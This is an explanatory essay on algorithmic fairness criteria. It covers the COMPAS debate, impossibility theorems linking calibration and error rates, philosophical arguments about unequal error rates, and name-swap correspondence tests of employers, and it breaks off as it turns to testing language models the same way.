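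By the same formula, the different base rates account for about 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates in the COMPAS data. Combining the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate with the black defendants' base rate gives a false positive rate of 38%, compared with the 23.5% that white defendants actually had. Swapping the groups gives a similar estimate. Most of the remaining gap arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were.

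Developers can't change the base rates, so they can't equalise PPV and both error rates at once. Chouldechova considers a version of COMPAS that keeps the same PPV for both groups and lowers the black defendants' false positive rate to the white defendants' level. The false negative rate for black defendants would have to rise to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of those who would be rearrested. The alternative is to equalise both error rates and give up predictive parity. If COMPAS had made errors about black defendants at the same rates as about white defendants, a flagged black defendant would have had a 70% chance of rearrest, compared with 59% for a flagged white defendant.

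Chouldechova thinks that giving up predictive parity may be preferable in some cases because of how a flag can affect people. If a flag added a year to a sentence, then at ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would never have been rearrested, black defendants would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. The difference is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by twelve months.

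### The same conflict for scores

Replacing a flag with a score keeps more information but does not avoid the problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required calibration within groups and two conditions that resemble equal error rates: the average score must be the same in both groups among people in whom the outcome occurs, and also among people in whom it does not.

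The proof is short. Let y be the average score of the people in whom the outcome occurs and x the average score of the others, each the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score over everyone is py + (1 − p)x. Calibration also requires this average to equal p, because at every score s a share s of the people have the outcome, so the scores add up to the number of people who have it. Therefore:

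$$p = py + (1-p)x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(1-y) = (1-p)x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

The last equation must hold in both groups with the same x and y. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone who has the outcome must score exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

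With base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the two-group example, the equation becomes x = 1 − y in group A and x = (1 − y)/4 in group B. If people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, the average for people without it must be 0.3 in A and 0.075 in B.

The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. It applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to software, so replacing the tool with a human would not remove the conflict. The basic discovery is also older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that by the 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they could not all hold at once.

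### Which criteria can hold together

Matsui Smola and Smola show that the conflict extends to equal selection rates. The full form of that criterion requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores. Calibrated scores can't meet this requirement when base rates differ, because each group's average score must equal its base rate.

Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. Suppose the outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and a tool flags 70% of the people in whom it occurs and 30% of the others in both groups. The tool then flags 50% of group A and 38% of group B. This 12-point gap is the difference in base rates (30 points) multiplied by the difference between the 70% and 30% flagging rates (40 points). The gap disappears only if the tool flags people with and without the outcome equally often, and then the flag gives no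 information about the outcome.

Weaker combinations of fairness criteria can still be met. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, give the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school may want to select equal shares of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and to miss equal shares of those in each group who need help. It can do both if it accepts that the share of pupils who get tutoring they don't need will differ between the two groups.

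For a tool that only flags people or leaves them unflagged, the main combinations are as follows:

| Criteria, when base rates differ | Can they hold together? |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and both error rates equal | Only if a flag says nothing about the outcome |
| Equal selection rates, with the outcome equally common among flagged people and among unflagged people | No |
| Equal PPV and both error rates equal | Only if the tool never flags anyone wrongly |
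| Equal PPV and equal false negative rates | Yes, with unequal false positive rates |
| Equal PPV and equal false positive rates | Yes, within limits, with unequal false negative rates |
| Equal selection rates and equal false negative rates | Yes, within limits, with unequal false positive rates |

The exception in the third row applies to a tool that flags only people who are certain to have the predicted outcome. Such a tool has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can miss the same share of true cases in each. In practice, tools that predict human behaviour are nowhere near this good.

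### How close a tool can come

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people need. Bell and colleagues argue that a gap of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They find that with small tolerances and moderately different base rates, many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV satisfy all three criteria. Their experiments on five real datasets support this. Satisfying all three tends to be easier when there are few places to fill, such as interview slots.

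Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved a theorem about approximate fairness that sounds more pessimistic. If all three of their conditions nearly hold, the prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The two results are compatible because "nearly" can be a loose requirement when the gaps are as wide as five points.

ProPublica's counts show that the approximate approach can bring error rates and PPV close to equal across groups, but can also hide how this was done. Suppose a court had cleared 35% of the flagged black defendants at random. The false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen to 29%, against 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rate would have risen to 53%, against 48%. The PPV would have stayed at 63%, against 59%. All three gaps are below six points, so an auditor who accepted gaps of up to six points would have passed the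 tool.

But among unflagged people, 44% of the black defendants would have been rearrested, compared with 29% of the white defendants. The change would widen that gap from 6 points to 15. COMPAS would also have missed about 480 more people who were later rearrested. A higher threshold for black defendants would probably have done less damage than a lottery, since it would have cleared the people with the lowest scores first. The example still shows that a tool can meet a short list of criteria and have a large gap on a measure outside the list.

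Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula for how such gaps trade off. It applies to any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

$$\delta_B + \delta_C = MSE \times \big[P(G=A \mid Y=1) - P(G=A \mid Y=0)\big]$$

Here δ_B adds up the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and δ_C adds up the differences in how often the outcome occurs among people with the same score. Both sums give more weight to outcomes and scores that are common and include many people from each group. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between score and outcome. The bracket measures how much more common group A is among people with the outcome than among people without it.

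Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If both kinds of gap are zero, the budget must be zero, which requires either perfect prediction or equal base rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore a special case.

The formula can be applied to flags if every flagged person gets a score equal to the overall PPV and every unflagged person gets a score equal to the outcome rate among all unflagged people. In the two-group example, the budget is then 0.053. About a third of it comes from the unequal false positive rates, and the rest comes from the unflagged people, among whom the outcome is much more common in A than in B.

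Now suppose someone equalises the error rates by clearing 11% of the flagged people in group B at random and flagging 25% of the unflagged ones at random. Group B then has the same error rates as group A:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 30% and 7.5% | 30% and 30% |
| False negative rate, A and B | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| PPV, A and B | 70% and 70% | 70% and 37% |
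| People wrongly flagged in B | 60 | 240 |
| Budget | 0.053 | 0.064 |

The error rates now match, but the budget is a fifth larger and consists entirely of differences in reliability. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they tested existing fairness methods on COMPAS and other standard datasets. Methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another, and the budget grew when they made predictions less accurate.

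They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements when the outcome is yes or no. This is true of the sum of the gaps, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as they acknowledge, so a small sum can hide large gaps. A more accurate tool also might not reduce the particular gap that people worry about.

When the goal is equal selection rates, a more accurate tool makes the conflict with equal error rates worse. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for a tool that makes yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the tool's power to separate people. That power is the share it flags among people with the outcome minus the share it flags among the others. COMPAS separated people so weakly that this limit is only about 3.5 percentage points on ProPublica's data, while the actual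 sum was 45 points. With a perfect tool, the gap in selection rates would equal the full difference in base rates, which was 12 points.

### Separate thresholds and what they cost

The usual way to bring a finished tool closer to one of these criteria is to give each group its own threshold. This doesn't require retraining, but the user has to know each person's group and act on it. In the United States, doing so can count as disparate treatment if the groups are defined by race or sex.

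Exactly equal error rates may require thresholds with a random element, so that some people with a borderline score are flagged and others are not. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the best rules of this kind for COMPAS and two sets of income data, using ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict got decisions as informative as the best single threshold could have given it. Only the group that was easier to predict was worse off, because its decisions became less informative until they matched the other group's. Similarly, in the lottery above, 180 more people in group B are wrongly flagged and nobody in group A is better off.

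Requiring predictive parity also lowers accuracy. Benger and Ligett worked out the most accurate rule under which the outcome is equally common among flagged people in each group, and equally common among unflagged people in each group. On the FICO data, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. On California census data, where the task was to predict whether a person's income exceeded a certain level and the groups were men and women, it fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. The criterion did not hold exactly on new data because the calibration was an estimate, but the remaining gaps were only about half a percentage point.

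These losses look small, but the rules can be hard to defend to the people they affect. In the FICO case, no threshold for white people would produce the required figures, so the rule ignores some of the information in their scores and decides some cases partly at random. A person with a higher score can therefore lose out to one with a lower score. For COMPAS, the rule flags every black defendant with a score of 5 or more, but it might not flag a white defendant with a score of 5. The rule for white defendants is again partly random, and the closest fixed threshold is 6.

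The problem gets harder with more groups, because each group has its own range of achievable figures. Benger and Ligett warn that with many groups, there may be no combination of figures that is achievable for all of them.

### Ways around the theorems

Equal base rates would remove the conflict, but resampling hiring data to equalise them does not change how employers treat people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an attempt by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The groups then appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study, in which researchers test how employers respond to comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

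Another idea is to remove everything that reveals a person's group from the data before training the tool. Matsui Smola and Smola show that this runs into the same obstacle. If the remaining data look the same for both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, and the base rates differ, then the data cannot help predict the outcome at all. Existing methods remove only part of the group information. In tests on the same three datasets, most of them lost much more predictive power than was mathematically necessary.

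The theorem that gives the paper its name is broader. If the groups' data differ in any way, even with equal base rates, a tool will always violate some fairness criterion, however many others it satisfies. This is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, although the violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about, since the theorem counts every difference between the groups' data.

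A more practical option is to apply different criteria at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin point to work by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, who showed in 2020 that a score can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. A judge could then interpret the score the same way for every defendant. This works only if the decisions follow the score in a predictable way. Benger and Ligett mention another approach, from a 2019 paper by Ran Canetti and colleagues, in which the tool leaves some cases undecided. Someone else must then decide them, and those decisions can be biased too.

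The theorems also assume that the outcome either occurs or does not. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the conflict disappears because the outcome is a quantity. To put their case in terms of lending, suppose borrowers repay any share of a loan from none to all, with every share equally likely. A tool can predict only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for those who won't. One group makes up 90% of the borrowers who repay more than half and 10% of the rest, but within each of these categories, the two groups' repayments have the same distribution.

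The groups' average repayments are then 70% and 30%, and the tool's predictions are far from perfect. Both kinds of fairness still hold exactly, because people with the same prediction repay the same amount on average in both groups, and people who repay the same amount always get the same prediction.

The example is artificial, because the tool never puts anyone in the wrong half. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict returns if one group's share of the people rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The tool in the example breaks the second condition, since its prediction jumps from 25% to 75% between a borrower who repays just under half and one who repays just over half. Most prediction methods pull uncertain cases towards the average, so jumps like this are probably uncommon.

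## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The impossibility proofs create a dilemma only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. If a tool can be fair without equal error rates, nobody has to choose between them and calibration. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates.

### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an imaginary case to argue that a predictor can be fair even if its error rates differ between groups. Everyone in a population gets a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

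The argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.
3. The coin predictor can violate all the usual group criteria except calibration within groups.

It follows that fairness requires none of these criteria, with the possible exception of calibration.

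Hedden supports the third premise with an example. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
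| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads (PPV) | 75% | 60% |
| Heads among those predicted tails | 12.5% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and the predictor fails ten of them. The impossibility proofs can't explain these failures, because the two rooms have equal base rates. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to fifty-fifty.

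### Objections to the coin argument

One objection to calling the predictor fair is that its predictions could hardly be unfair when nothing depends on them. Hedden replies that this concedes that the predictor is fair, and that adding prizes that depended on the predictions would not make it unfair to anyone because of their room. Hedden also thinks that a belief can be objectionable even if nobody acts on it, for example when someone disbelieves a witness because of her race.

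Other philosophers think the fairness of a score depends on how it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that extra false positives for black inmates seem unfair if a flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. Hedden would say that any unfairness then lies in the decision, not the prediction. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters to auditors, who usually have to judge how a court uses a tool as well as the tool's scores.

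A more damaging objection is that neither room in Hedden's case has a history of mistreatment. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without making the predictions for others unreasonably worse. Hedden's case is not a counterexample to this criterion, because neither room is disadvantaged and nobody could improve the predictor. The first premise therefore rules out only criteria that are supposed to hold for any two groups, so a criterion that applies only to groups with a history of mistreatment could still be correct.

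Hedden anticipates part of this objection. If people are sorted into two rooms at random, a calibrated prediction of their real behaviour, such as loan default, may still fail the other criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But the rooms remain arbitrary, and random sorting rarely produces groups as different as those in the example. If a lottery sent 20 of the example's 40 people to each room, the chance of exactly this split would be about one in 138 billion. This does not refute Hedden, because a counterexample only has to be possible. A similar gap between two large social groups would still call for some explanation other than luck.

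Predictions about people also rest on different evidence from predictions about coins. A label describes one coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on what other people with similar records did. Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi replied directly to Hedden in a paper whose title states that "morally distinct types of predictions" need different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023) summarises the reply in *People are not coins*. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher David Grant's related worry that reliable borrowers in a poor neighbourhood may have no way to show that they differ from their neighbours. The people in Hedden's rooms don't have this problem because every coin's label is correct.

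The special status of calibration can also be challenged. Lily Hu points out that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups and not for others. In room A, nine of the twelve people with 0.75 coins get heads and three get tails. A score of 0.75 is wrong for either subgroup taken alone. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hedden's defenders could answer that only socially important groups count, but that is hard to reconcile with an argument in which the groups are arbitrary rooms.

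Besides being calibrated, the predictor meets a criterion proposed by Benjamin Eva, that each group's average score should match its base rate. The average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room.

Hedden is also cautious about calibration. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that each coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B had a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor would have to use the person's room, which conflicts with the idea that fair predictions ignore group membership. Hedden is inclined to give up that idea rather than calibration, but leaves open that the case may be a real dilemma.

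### Infra-marginality

The coin example is extreme, but the same effect occurs whenever two groups have different spreads of risk. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, every risk estimate is correct, and a court flags everyone whose risk is above 50%:

| Risk | Flagged? | People in group A | Outcome occurs in A | People in group B | Outcome occurs in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
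| 40% | No | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 60% | Yes | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 80% | Yes | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |

The false positive rate is 50% in group A (20 of 40 people) and 17% in group B (10 of 60). The false negative rates are the reverse, 17% in A and 50% in B. Yet the court holds everyone to the same standard, because in both groups a person with a 60% risk gets a flag and a person with a 40% risk does not.

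Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, where a slightly different risk would change the decision. A court with a double standard would have a different threshold for each group, so it would flag people in one group at a risk that it tolerated in the other. Error rates are averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how many people in each group have high or low risks. Researchers first found the problem in the outcome test, a check for bias in human decisions.

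Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that error rates are a poor test of discrimination. They defend a single threshold by comparing costs and benefits. Suppose that detaining someone costs c, and that preventing a crime is worth b. Detaining a person whose risk is r then has an expected benefit of r × b, so it is worthwhile only if:

$$r \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

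If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold for detaining someone is a 50% chance that they would otherwise commit a crime. The threshold is the same for everyone for whom the good and harm are the same, whatever their group.

To equalise the error rates, the court would have to abandon this common standard. It could bring the false positive rates in the table close together by flagging people in group B with a 40% risk, which would raise that group's rate to 47%. It would then detain 30 people in B while releasing people in A with the same risk.

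Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the harm of equalising false positive rates with the COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. If society were willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold for detention would be a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would set the threshold at 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper's text assigns 17% to black defendants, but this appears to be a slip, since its argument has white defendants facing the stricter threshold. A court would then detain white defendants with a 20% risk and release black defendants with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups would lose, because much violent crime occurs within communities and the released defendants' victims would often be black.

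They also show that a lower false positive rate can result from worse predictions. Their risk estimates ranked a defendant who committed a new violent offence above one who did not 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. They then replaced black defendants' high and low risk estimates with averages. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the 76% had fallen to 57%, not much better than guessing.

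A group's false positive rate can fall because the group is treated more harshly. Suppose police start arresting members of group A for minor drug offences, which brings 50 more people before the court, each with a 20% risk. The court flags none of them. Group A's false positive rate drops from 50% to 25%, although the court wrongly flags the same 20 people as before and police have arrested 50 more.

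A tool with unequal error rates may still be unfair. A secretly lower threshold for group A would also raise that group's false positive rate, and an auditor who saw only the error rates could not tell the two explanations apart. The case for one threshold also assumes that the risk estimates are right and that mistakes harm everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a black defendant may do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), Robert Long also argues against equal false positive rates, and holds that fairness means giving equal weight to the harm errors do in each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he would set different thresholds where that harm differs.

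### Error rates as evidence

The law professor Deborah Hellman accepts much of the infra-marginality argument but still thinks error rates matter. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman separates belief from action. Predictive parity concerns how much a judge should believe a score. Fairness, in Hellman's view, is mainly about how people are treated, so equal reliability is the wrong measure of it.

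In one of Hellman's examples, a professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. That alone does not show that the exam is unfair to men, because it also matters whether the mistakes give them better or worse grades than they deserve.

Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. Criminal courts traditionally accept that ten guilty people may go free to spare one innocent person, while airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. Each balance reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. If juries required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a probability above 50% to convict black defendants, everyone would recognise a double standard. Hellman argues that weighing the two errors differently for different races would be a double standard too.

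She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups, and calls equal ratios "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The tool seems to have applied something like the airport's standard to black defendants and the criminal court's to white defendants.

Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. In the table above, the ratio is 3 in group A and one-third in group B, although both groups have the same threshold. Unequal ratios are therefore not unfair in themselves, but she thinks they should be investigated, for two reasons.

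First, the data may be wrong. If police watch one group more closely, its arrest rate will overstate its crime rate. A large gap in error ratios is a reason to pay for better data.

The second is that a tool can use accurate data and still carry an old injustice into a new setting, which Hellman calls "compounding injustice". Suppose that people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against a prisoner may predict correctly, but it makes him suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to him. Likewise, if black pupils left school early because their schools were bad, a tool that treats little schooling as a sign of risk harms them again.

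A critic could reply that different base rates already give an auditor both reasons to investigate, so the error ratio adds no information. Hellman answers that the ratio shows how the difference in base rates affects people, and so how much is at stake. That seems a fair defence of using the ratio as a prompt to investigate, but a weak defence of using it as a measurement, because its size depends on the threshold and the spread of risks as well as on any injustice.

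Hellman and Hedden disagree less about unequal error rates than it first appears, since Hedden allows that failing one of the ten criteria may be some evidence of unfairness. They disagree more about calibration, which Hedden considers the most plausible requirement of fairness and Hellman considers mainly a guide to belief.

Another dispute concerns whose interests count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would ask whether a crime-control tool does a minority group more good than harm overall, counting the benefit to potential victims it protects. Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to others. For example, an exam that wrongly gives well-prepared men low grades may reduce competition for jobs for unprepared men who never took it, but it is still unfair to the men who did.

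### Unjust base rates and the policy around the tool

Base rates can result from injustice even when they are recorded perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of lending in the United States, where the average black person has less wealth and income than the average white person, partly because of past discrimination. An accurate tool may therefore give black applicants lower scores on average, even if race is not one of its inputs. Hellman thinks lenders have a moral reason not to extend the original wrong, though other reasons can outweigh it. Benjamin Eidelson reaches a similar conclusion by considering the consequences, since inequality along racial lines causes harm of its own.

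Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helped cause the differences in recorded reoffending. They deny that this makes the estimates inaccurate, or that changing the scores to equalise error rates would lead to better policy.

Hedden suggests that a government may do better to keep an accurate risk tool and reduce inequality by other means. Similarly, a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour may burden poorer commuters. Exempting them would weaken the effect on traffic, so the city might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible and that the people who design a tool rarely control tax policy. In such cases there can be good reason to change or abandon a tool that is fair in itself.

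Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) focuses on the policy around the tool. Green criticises what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which examines a single decision in isolation. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores may be fair in this narrow sense while reproducing the inequality between applicants' schools. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, aims to reduce both the social differences that exist before the decision and the harm to people who receive an unfavourable one.

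The criteria would not conflict if base rates were equal, and unequal errors would matter less if an unfavourable decision did less harm. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, where a flag added a year, the average sentences of black and white defendants who would not have been rearrested differed by 2.6 months. If the flag added 30 days instead, the difference would be about six days with the same error rates.

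Green calls this an escape from the impossibility result, although the theorems still apply to any tool used while base rates differ. His approach makes the conflict less important, but it may take years, and judges who must decide cases now still need a threshold. It also allows for the conclusion that the best policy may not involve prediction at all, which cannot be reached by comparing error rates. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that a tool's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

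### A calibrated score that discriminates

Like error rates, calibration can mislead, because it can make a discriminatory tool look fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that tries to avoid lending to black applicants by basing its scores on postal code alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scores are still calibrated by race if black and white applicants from the same area default equally often.

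An invented example shows how much this can hide. A bank has 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants and lends to anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 20%. Hillside is home to 800 of the white and 200 of the black applicants, all with a 10% risk. The other 200 white and 800 black applicants live in Riverside, where the average risk is 30%. But 60% of the Riverside applicants of each race have steady incomes and a risk of only 10%, while the other 40% have a risk of 60%.

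| Information the bank uses | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 80% | 20% |
| Neighbourhood, income and credit history | 92% | 68% |

Both sets of scores are calibrated for both races, and the bank applies one threshold in each case. But when the bank looks only at the neighbourhood, it turns away 480 black and 120 white applicants who are as likely to repay as the people it approves in Hillside. This practice resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to people in particular areas. It can also happen without bad intent, when a developer leaves out useful information.

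An auditor with only the bank's scores and the repayment records could not discover this by checking calibration. The auditor would need the information the bank ignored, to test whether it separates good borrowers from bad ones. Hedden also accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

It is harder to say how much information a bank must use. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the neighbourhood lender discriminatory because it gives up profit by refusing creditworthy people. If checking incomes cost more than the extra loans would earn, the bank would not be discriminatory by that reasoning, although the refused applicants would be no better off. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects more generally that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change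 the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

### Treating similar people similarly

The Riverside applicants might complain that the bank refused them while approving people just like them elsewhere. This complaint does not depend on comparing group averages. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed a criterion of this kind, called individual fairness, which requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision D about two people, x and x′, it can be written as:

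$$|P(D=1 \mid x) - P(D=1 \mid x')| \le d(x, x')$$

The left side is the difference between their chances of a favourable decision. The function d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

If d is the difference in risk, the criterion rules out a fixed approval threshold. People with risks of 49% and 51% are 0.02 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by no more than two percentage points, but a threshold of 50% gives one of them a loan and rejects the other. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to make approval partly random near the threshold or vary the terms of the loan gradually with risk.

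What the formula requires depends on how d measures similarity. A bank that measured similarity by neighbourhood would satisfy the formula even if it refused every good borrower in Riverside. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Dwork and colleagues did not specify how to measure similarity, and favour comparing people by their estimated risk. But in Colby, the imaginary town where women earn less for the same work, a woman and a man with the same job differ in their ability to repay. Whether to count them as similar depends on whether one thinks a lender should consider pay even when it is unfair.

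Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could likewise claim to treat like cases alike. Green observes that equal error rates reflect the idea that people who go on to behave alike should be treated alike, while calibration and predictive parity reflect the idea that people who are equally likely to reoffend should be treated alike.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can define similarity apart from group membership. Fabian Beigang proposes comparing matched people who differ only in the protected trait. But matching could remove part of the trait if, as Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue, traits such as sex consist partly of social patterns. If society steers men towards mathematics, a tool that favours mathematics graduates is not clearly blind to sex. Hellman thinks individual fairness can express the demand that a tool treat people rationally, but not the demand that it treat them as equals.

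### How people judge unequal performance

Because experts disagree, some researchers have asked other people what they consider fair. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (March 2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked participants about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The 28 questions varied how accurate a model was when trained on data from one race alone and how much training data there was for each race.

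In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that raised both races to the higher accuracy was less certain.

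That last comparison is surprising, because raising race B to 88% would help race B's patients without harming race A's. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged changes against the original figures. Some participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for both races.

Participants rated the three final systems similarly when the race with the more accurate model also had three or 20 times as much data, but more clearly favoured keeping the accuracy gap when that race had less data. Tong and colleagues infer that people are more willing to accept unequal performance if it seems to come from a harder task than if it may come from poor data collection.

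The experiment tests infra-marginality only indirectly. The survey showed differences in accuracy, not different base rates judged at a common threshold, because the researchers feared base rates would confuse participants. Cancer detection also differs from bail, since patients of both races want an accurate diagnosis, while a defendant may prefer a mistake in his favour. Of the 380 people who started the survey, only 85 finished it and passed the quality checks, and most of those rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. Their answers may not match those of the general public, or of people such a system has wrongly flagged.

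## Changing only the name or group

A gap in selection rates or error rates does not show whether the decision-maker reacted to the group itself or to something else that differs between the groups. In a correspondence test, researchers separate the two by submitting matched cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually a name, and comparing the responses. Because they assign the names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain a consistent gap.

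### Tests on employers

The best-known test is in Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, and vice versa. They then sorted the résumés into a better and a worse group, and added details such as volunteer work or a certificate to those in the better group.

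To choose names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They also asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. Jerome and Maurice failed this check because many people did not recognise them as black names.

In 2001 and 2002 the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, usually sending two better and two worse résumés to each. They randomly gave one résumé of each quality a black name and the other a white name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience.

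A better résumé also raised the callback rate more for white names (from 8.5% to 10.8%) than for black names (from 6.2% to 6.7%).

A single advertisement provides very little evidence about an employer, since 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, therefore tested the same companies many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, aiming to cover 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs with one black and one white name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names within 30 days.

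That gap of 2.1 percentage points corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but the experiment leaves almost no doubt that the names caused the gap. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost.

Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between the sexes varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

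### Tests on language models

Researchers can run the same test on a language model, which is trained on text and responds to written requests. They give it a job and a candidate's profile, ask for a decision, and repeat the request in a separate conversation with a different name. Kline and colleagues spread their applications over several days to avoid suspicion, but this is unnecessary with a model because it has no memory of the other conversation.

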